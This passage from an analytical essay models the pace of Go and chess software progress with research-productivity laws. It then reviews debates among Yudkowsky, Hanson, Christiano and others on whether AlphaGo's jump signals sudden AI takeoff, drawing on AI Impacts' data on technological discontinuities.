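| 5 | 3,200 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

The best program's efficiency doubles each year until year 3 and grows tenfold each year after that. It does not jump in year 3, because the two methods are equally efficient when one overtakes the other.

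The record leaps if nobody builds a full-scale program with the new method until years after it overtakes the old one. If the first such program comes out in year 5, the record goes from 800 in year 3 to 1,600 in year 4 and 80,000 in year 5. The new program is then 25 times as efficient as the best old-method program that year. In general, the leap is the ratio of the two yearly growth factors, here 10/2 = 5, raised to the number of years between the year the new method overtakes the old and the year of the first full-scale program.

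Part of AlphaGo's jump fits this pattern. In the match results that Maddison and colleagues published in December 2014, their best program, which combined a network with a search, was about level with Pachi, or some 660 points below Crazy Stone. Ten months later AlphaGo was 961 points above Crazy Stone. If neural programs improved steadily in between, they passed the best Monte Carlo programs around April 2015, while DeepMind was working in private. Without DeepMind, the public record would have continued with Darkforest and the neural version of Zen, and their gains look much more like a kink.

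Something similar happened in chess. According to the Stockfish project, programmers first introduced this type of network in shogi and later brought it to chess. The idea had therefore been developing for some time before it appeared all at once in Stockfish's record.

Hidden progress makes the jump easier to understand, but the rise is still very steep. Neural programs gained about 1,600 points in ten months, and the old method's parameters cannot account for that. Each method would need its own θ and starting level, and perhaps its own β and λ. If the record follows whichever of two smooth curves is higher, it does not follow a single Jones law, even if each curve does.

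### The best of many random draws

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) treats research as a search through possible techniques. Each idea is a random draw from a distribution of qualities, and people use only the best idea found so far. After many draws, most new ideas are worse than the best one, so progress slows. The chance that draw number K sets a record is 1/K, whatever the distribution, and the expected number of records after K draws is about ln K + 0.58. On average, a thousand ideas yield about seven or eight records, and a million yield about fourteen.

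Kortum tried to explain why the number of patents and productivity growth in the United States stayed about constant while research employment rose, sixfold in four decades according to his later journal article, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). He showed that a constant flow of patents produces steady exponential growth only if qualities follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−β).

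Charles Jones, the economist behind the Jones law, later worked out in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) how the best of K draws generally depends on K. For a Pareto distribution, the best draw grows in proportion to K^(1/β). If each person-year of effort is one draw, A^β therefore grows in proportion to total effort. This is also the solution of the Jones law with λ = 1, so r is 1/β here too. The same process produces both the smooth law, which describes the average path, and the jumps, which occur at each new record.

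The model also predicts the distribution of jump sizes. With a Pareto distribution, the chance that a new record beats the old one by a factor of J or more is J^(−β), no matter how good the old one was. For a 1,000-fold jump, this chance is 1/27 with the chess β and 1/1,000 with a β of 1.

A chance of one in 27 would make AlphaGo unremarkable, but the same β fits Stockfish badly. It implies that about 65% of Stockfish's improvements should have been 2.5-fold or larger, but only one of the 255 recorded measurements was that large. The model produces smooth progress only when there are many separate searches. Kortum assumes a vast number of products, each with its own best technique, so luck averages out over the economy. A chess engine also has many parts that developers improve separately. AlphaGo replaced several of the main parts of a Go program in one step, so the relevant draws may be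 whole methods. Go programs have had only three leading methods, and the two changes between them are far too few to estimate the shape of the tail.

After a large jump, Kortum's 1994 model gives the same slowdown as the fixed law, because a record that is 1,000 times better takes 1,000^β times as many draws to beat. The course notes *Innovation as a search process* point out that when a constant number of researchers draw from an unchanging distribution, improvements become ever rarer and growth falls to zero. The notes argue that real researchers learn from the state of the art where to look next, and they modify the model so that the worst idea anyone would try improves in step with the best. Records then keep arriving at a constant rate. This matches what happened after AlphaGo Zero, when KataGo and other projects started from its published design. However, the modified model also involves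 changed parameters, since the improved distribution has the same effect as a higher θ.

Jones keeps the distribution fixed and changes the number of draws. In his model an idea is a recipe that combines existing ingredients, and N ingredients give 2^N possible recipes. The number of recipes grows so fast that progress can be exponential even if extremely good recipes are rare, as they are under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. But each improvement is small. With an exponential distribution and a million recipes already tried, the chance that the next record is at least twice as good as the last is about one in a million.

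The idea of combining ingredients fits AlphaGo, which combined tree search, networks from image recognition and training by self-play. Nobody could have tried that recipe before all of its ingredients existed. But if the values of recipes follow an exponential distribution, the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients, so going from ten ingredients to eleven yields a gain of only about 10%. A 300-fold gain needs either a heavy-tailed distribution or new ingredients that are far more valuable than the earlier ones.

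Jones tests the two models with patent counts. If ideas are large, as in Kortum's model, a constant flow of new ideas is enough for steady growth. If they are small, the flow has to rise. The United States granted around 40,000 patents a year to domestic inventors in 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 it granted 390,000 in total, about half of them to foreigners. Legal changes explain some of this rise, but a separate count of breakthrough patents also rose more than 20-fold over a century. The evidence favours small ideas for the economy as a whole. It is weak evidence about a single program, where the effect of one large idea is not averaged with the effects of many others.

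### Data that could separate the explanations

Testing for hidden progress would require dated ratings of the new programs from before they took the lead. Rating DeepMind's internal versions from 2014 and 2015 against Crazy Stone on fixed hardware would show whether the networks improved steadily or suddenly. A record of failed attempts would help in applying the search models, which treat each research attempt as a draw, because the number of draws matters as much as the best one.

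To tell whether a jump came from luck or from changed parameters, one needs to know the pace of progress after it and the level of effort. For Go, the pace is known fairly well, but the effort is poorly known. A measure of effort that combined people, training runs and experiments would show whether the chess value of β really is too high for Go.

Even with better data, one jump would not be enough to decide between the explanations, because each has a parameter or assumption that can be adjusted to fit the jump. A single extreme value is compatible with almost any α below 2. A new θ can match any change of pace. Under hidden progress, a 300-fold leap could come from a method that gained a factor of ten per year on the old one for two and a half years before anyone noticed, or a factor of 300 in one year. The switch to Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 is not a usable second case, because the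 efficiency gain across it is not finite.

Jumps from many fields would be more informative than Go alone. If jumps were rare noise, their sizes should follow one distribution, and growth should slow after each jump, more so after larger ones. If new methods bring new stocks of gains, growth should recover instead. The Go record is evidence against luck alone, since large gains continued after AlphaGo appeared. It fits hidden progress up to 2015 followed by a new stock of gains.

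### What a single r means across the jump

A naive r for a long period is an average of the values for its parts, weighted by how much research input grew in each. The number of AI papers grew at a constant rate, so each part's weight is its length in years. Eight years at 5.2, four at 28 and three at 7.8 average 12, the value for 2006 to 2020.

Returns were close to 12 in few of those years. The figure combines returns of about 6 in ordinary years with one burst of 28, so it depends on how often bursts occur. If a burst like that of 2014 to 2017 happens once in 15 years, 12 is a fair long-run average. If it happens once in 30 years, the average is about 9. One burst is too few to tell which is right, and an error range based on the scatter around a fitted line would not include this uncertainty.

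Stockfish's r is much less sensitive. Its 2020 jump accounts for only about a fifth of the logarithmic growth in the series, whereas 2014 to 2017 accounts for 63% in Go.

### A forecast from the start of 2014

Suppose an analyst at the start of 2014 had known the estimates used here, a 360-fold gain since 2006 and three people on the leading program throughout. The table shows the gain by the end of 2017 that the analyst would have forecast with three versions of the Jones law. One column assumes that the team stayed at three, and the other assumes that the analyst knew in advance that DeepMind would spend 70 person-years. The first two rows set λ to 1. The last uses the chess values of β and λ and takes only the general pace from Go.

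| Fitted law | r | Forecast with three people | Forecast with DeepMind's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort counted from 1990 | 14.5 | 9-fold | 19,000-fold |
| Effort counted from 2003 | 4.5 | 4-fold | 170-fold |
| Stockfish's β and λ | 0.83 | 2-fold | 4-fold |

The estimated gain was 7 million-fold, with a range of 60,000-fold to 110 million-fold. With three people, the best forecast is worth about 320 Elo points, or a little over one rank on KGS. Using AI papers as the input gives a forecast gain of 19-fold, because that forecast continues the earlier rate for four more years.

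Knowing about DeepMind's team improves the forecast a great deal in the first row and hardly at all in the last. Even the largest forecast is a third of the lowest estimate of what happened, and it assumes an r far above any published for other software. The analyst could not have determined from the record up to 2014 which row to trust. The leading team had stayed the same size throughout, so the data contained no information about λ, and the analyst would have had to guess what a team seven times as large could do.

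## How the Go record is used in arguments about sudden AI progress

An analyst who fitted any of the three laws to Go at the start of 2014 would have forecast much less progress than occurred. AI forecasters have argued ever since about what this means for software with broader abilities.

The argument about Go continues a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson over whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it would soon be more capable than the rest of the world put together. They called this "foom". Yudkowsky thought it likely, and Hanson did not.

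### A large gain from few new techniques

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson's view, an AI system's skill in a field should depend mainly on accumulated knowledge of it and on specialised parts that many companies build, and much less on the system's basic design. He argued that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified the design and got a stronger player, and that this single laboratory had moved far ahead of everyone else.

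Yudkowsky also stressed the speed. In two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far beyond any human, without any of them improving its own design. He had expected that kind of pace from self-improving AI and concluded that self-improvement isn't necessary for it. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains.

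In 2021 he used Go to argue against a different claim, that an AI system with nearly all the technology of a very powerful one should have nearly the same effect on the world. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes the passage. He argued that the techniques had progressed smoothly, with DeepMind adding only a little to existing ones, such as training on specialised chips, but that AlphaGo still broke the trend in playing strength.

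In terms of the Jones law, this claim is about whether θ and r are stable. If a few new techniques can multiply efficiency 300-fold, θ can rise without warning, and an r fitted to earlier years is a poor guide to later ones. DeepMind's tests with parts of AlphaGo removed fit the claim quite well, since about half of its lead over Crazy Stone came from one new part, the value network. The further gains up to AlphaGo Zero fit it even better, because they came faster than a fixed law allows after such a jump.

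But effort increased even though few techniques were new. Training runs grew about 3,700-fold in chip-days between 2014 and 2017, so the specialised chips, which Yudkowsky listed as existing technology, were among the things that changed most. He also measured progress by whether a program could beat a professional in an even game, which leaves out the decades programs took to reach strong amateur level.

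Of Yudkowsky's other two points, the one about human knowledge has held up better, although KataGo learned faster with some knowledge of Go built in. The other was that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, it would be because they lacked Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. Other groups did build it, and within two years KataGo needed far less computing.

Ten years after the Lee Sedol match, Eric Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still found it mysterious how a ten-layer network could substitute for such a deep search. Researchers had long thought search could not solve Go. This may be the best version of Yudkowsky's argument, since nobody could have achieved the same result by running the old method on any realistic number of computers.

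### One game and the whole economy

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's first comments on Go. He agrees that innovation is uneven and that a small team working in secret can sometimes greatly improve a product with one idea. But he argues that such large gains are rare and that most of a product's value comes from many small ones. He adds that nations grow much more steadily than firms because a nation's output combines the work of many teams.

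Hanson saw nothing unusual in a Go program that improved suddenly, even if a small team had built it, because a Go program is more like a single product. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), software about as competent as people at nearly every mental task that matters to the economy, would be as broad as a nation. He asked people who expected a leap to AGI to collect a dataset of software projects and show that some kind of AI software has both larger jumps and wider uses than the rest.

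A reader's comment under the post describes how the winning program in the board game Arimaa gained about 400 Elo points in a year. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. In AlphaGo, adding the policy network to a program that used only playouts raised its rating by 959 points. Most software probably improves more like the Arimaa program than like AlphaGo.

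Hanson's position allows θ to jump in any single field, as long as r is fairly stable for broad software. The arithmetic supports his position if the tasks are separate. Suppose that a system performs 100 equally important tasks and a new method makes one of them 300 times as efficient. The geometric mean of the tasks' efficiencies rises by 6%. If each task used 1% of the system's computing power, the method saves just under 1% of the total.

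The calculation fails if one method improves many tasks at once, and Yudkowsky expects this to happen. He points to the human brain, which evolved to make tools and outwit rivals but can also do nuclear physics. The closest evidence from Go is AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi with the same method. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions the argument that AlphaZero was a leap in playing many games with one system. AI Impacts had not investigated this argument and did not know whether anyone had previously tried to build that ability. If nobody had, a leap would be much less significant.

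After AlphaGo Zero appeared, Hanson compared it to sorting algorithms and linear regression, which are also simple, general and better than people at what they do. Programmers have had such tools for decades and still solve most problems with complicated combinations of them. He argued that one more such tool is not much evidence either way. This seems a little too dismissive, because AlphaGo Zero became stronger as DeepMind removed parts, which is the reverse of what usually happens with software. But this happened in a game with fixed rules, where a program can generate its own practice games.

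### Small fields and new money

In September 2021 Yudkowsky had a written discussion with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects progress to be mostly smooth. Christiano tried to measure how surprising AlphaGo had been. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached 4 to 5 dan by 2012. About four years later, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, one of them from more computing power, so it was roughly on trend. AlphaGo Zero gained about eight more. Christiano concluded that DeepMind was then about six years ahead of the trend.

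Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit of progress in hindsight because they made progress look smooth. Christiano answered that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and redid the calculation in Elo. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five years, so the program was 11 years early. Allowing for faster hardware and inflated self-play ratings reduced this to between seven and nine years, but his final guess was about ten.

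His figure is larger than the five to seven years calculated earlier for AlphaGo because it includes the gains up to AlphaGo Zero. Christiano accepted that a ten-year lead is a lot for someone who expects smooth progress. He explained it by saying that hardly anyone had been investing in better Go programs. When a field is small, a well-funded newcomer can find large gains that nobody has looked for. As a field becomes more valuable, more people search it and find the gains earlier, so progress becomes smoother. He expects the software that leads to AGI to come from a very crowded field.

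The researcher Carl Shulman also argued, in the transcript *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), that software progress has been quite continuous by measures such as Elo in games or error on standard tests, without ten years of gains arriving at once. He said progress is smoother where the market is larger, and noted that DeepMind had enormously increased spending on Go software. This analysis was a large part of why he bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol. He won, but the bet is weaker evidence for his view than it may seem, because he also relied on the strength of the version that had beaten Fan Hui. He was forecasting a few months of progress after the jump in Go strength, not the jump itself.

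In the Jones law, this means that the parameters stayed the same while research input, I, rose steeply. Brundage had already made a similar adjustment for effort in 2016. The Go estimates fit this explanation if research input is measured in training runs, which gives an ordinary value of r, but not if it includes only the people on the leading team.

Go also shows how hard it is to say in advance whether a field is small. Before DeepMind started working on Go, the field would have looked neglected to an analyst who counted only Go programmers and crowded to one who counted everyone in AI.

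Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into this problem again in November 2021, over EfficientZero. The program builds on MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, and learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames. MuZero would have needed about four times as many, by one outside estimate. Yudkowsky saw a leap in a line of research that mattered to DeepMind. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, so he did not find another fourfold gain very surprising. He also doubted that DeepMind had tried hard to learn from so few frames.

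Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI coming from mainstream AI research rather than a small field like computer Go. Christiano agreed that it did. Their dispute over Go depends on this assumption, which the Go record can't settle because both accept that a small field can make sudden progress.

Shulman also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if a single discovery, rather than more computing power or data, suddenly improved automated programming or the solving of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. The improvement would have to be much bigger than the one that came from the transformer, the network design behind language models. Yudkowsky thought such an improvement more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but he did not predict one within any particular period.

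### A curve that outsiders could not see

One reply to the claim that progress is smooth comes from a reader's comment on an Astral Codex Ten post about the 2021 discussion. The reader accepts that a graph of DeepMind's internal ratings from 2014 to 2018 would probably have looked continuous, but objects that this was no help to people outside the company, who saw the gain all at once. The reader also objects that after the fact one can always find some group, period or measure that gives a straight line.

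Another commenter thought the technology itself was neither a sudden break nor a series of small steps. Researchers had published all the main parts of AlphaGo years earlier, including tree search, convolutional networks and the use of GPUs. DeepMind was the first to have the money, computers and knowledge to put them together well.

The objection means that a stable value of r is of limited use if only the leading laboratory has the data to estimate it. Outsiders have only the public record, in which the best program hardly improved for three years and then became 300 times as efficient. Nobody has published the internal ratings, so it is only an assumption that they rose smoothly. Issawiki suggests checking this by asking how many designs DeepMind tried and how good the second-best one was. If there were many and the second-best was nearly as good as the best, progress was probably gradual.

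Still, outsiders had some information to go on. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes a similar case in transatlantic travel. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane was about as fast as the best ocean liners were a few years later, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes got faster over the next 16 years, but none had the range to set a transatlantic speed record until 1919, when one crossed about four times as fast as any liner. Grace thinks anyone who tracked the speed of rockets separately could have predicted the similar jump made by intercontinental missiles in 1957.

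A forecaster could have tracked neural Go programs separately in the same way. The results Maddison and colleagues published in December 2014 showed that a second curve existed, but nobody could have calculated its slope from one point.

### How often technologies leap

AI Impacts, the research group where Grace worked, collected some data of the kind Hanson had asked for, though on technology in general. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. The group calls a jump robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

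Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had at least one jump that was both robust and large, meaning worth 100 years or more of progress. The average was 0.001 such jumps per trend per year, so a typical trend would have about a 3% chance of having one over thirty years. These jumps produced 14% of total progress, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. AI Impacts treats these figures as upper bounds because it picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

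The 32% figure may be too low or too high. A comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities* compares the AI Impacts results with another list of technologies. AI Impacts had also studied seven of the strong candidates on that list, and three of them had jumped, which suggests a higher rate. But many entries on the list are broad categories such as robotics, which contain many technologies that never jumped, so the commenter thought the true rate was probably much lower.

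Go is not among the 21 areas. *Discontinuous Progress* quotes a list of possible projects in which AI Impacts called recent Go programs a particularly important case to check, after adjusting for hardware. The group did study two AI trends, computer chess and the effect of AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the rise of deep learning in image recognition. It found no jump of ten years or more in either, although the trend for image recognition, the field that supplied AlphaGo's networks, was only two years long.

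By the same standard, the jump in Go would probably not count as large either. At the long-run pace of one rank a year, a large jump would have to cover 100 ranks, and the whole scale from beginner to top professional has only about 40. AlphaGo's jump, calculated at five to seven years of progress, falls short even of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and Christiano's estimate for AlphaGo Zero just reaches it. The answer would be different if the stall after 2012 were used as the earlier trend, or if software efficiency were the measure. AlphaGo's 300-fold gain over Crazy Stone makes up 23% of the logarithmic growth in efficiency between 2006 and 2020.

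AI Impacts also noticed that the pace of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those at least one change came together with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, jumps tend to begin periods of faster progress, as AlphaGo did. A Jones law with fixed parameters implies slower progress after a jump, so the observation bears directly on whether r is stable.

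The same data give Christiano and Hanson some support. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, including jumps that were not robust, while all other trends averaged 0.7. People usually care more about overall performance than about one feature, so this is roughly what one would expect if effort makes progress smoother. AI Impacts had not yet tested that explanation.

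### What current models do with r

Forecasters who model AI research have to decide whether r can change. In Forethought's 2025 analysis of automated research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson let r fall as software approaches its limits. This is sensible in principle, but Go shows how hard it is to know where the limits are. An analyst in 2014 could easily have mistaken the stall after 2012 for the approach to a limit on Go software, when it was only the limit of one method. A rule that r can only fall would have ruled out the rapid progress that followed.

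GATE, a 2025 model of AI investment and economic growth from Epoch AI, uses one pooled value of r, about 1.25. Applying this value to Go illustrates how much a single number can miss. The growth of the leading team from 3 people to 20 would have made programs 11 times as efficient between 2014 and 2017, while the growth of training runs would have made them 29,000 times as efficient. The estimated gain is 7 million-fold, and the lowest plausible figure is about 60,000-fold. The predicted gain is therefore about half the lowest plausible figure if computing counts as research input, and far below it if only people count.

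In these arguments, it is easy to confuse a sudden leap with progress that sustains itself. If software did all the research on itself, with β and λ fitted to Stockfish, a 300-fold leap in A would lower the growth rate by 38%, because r is below 1. With the same λ and an r of 1.25, the leap would raise the growth rate by 56%. A leap alone does not raise r above 1. A new method would have to change λ or β to do that, and the efficiency gain does not show whether it has.

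The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues allows for such changes by including temporary growth spurts. They estimate AI's feedback on its own research at about 9%. Progress would need 15% to sustain itself, so the feedback would have to become about 1.7 times as strong. For Go, the r based on AI papers rose more than fivefold from one period to the next. This r is a different quantity, and much of its rise probably reflects computing power that a count of papers leaves out, but the rise is a reason not to assume that such parameters change slowly.
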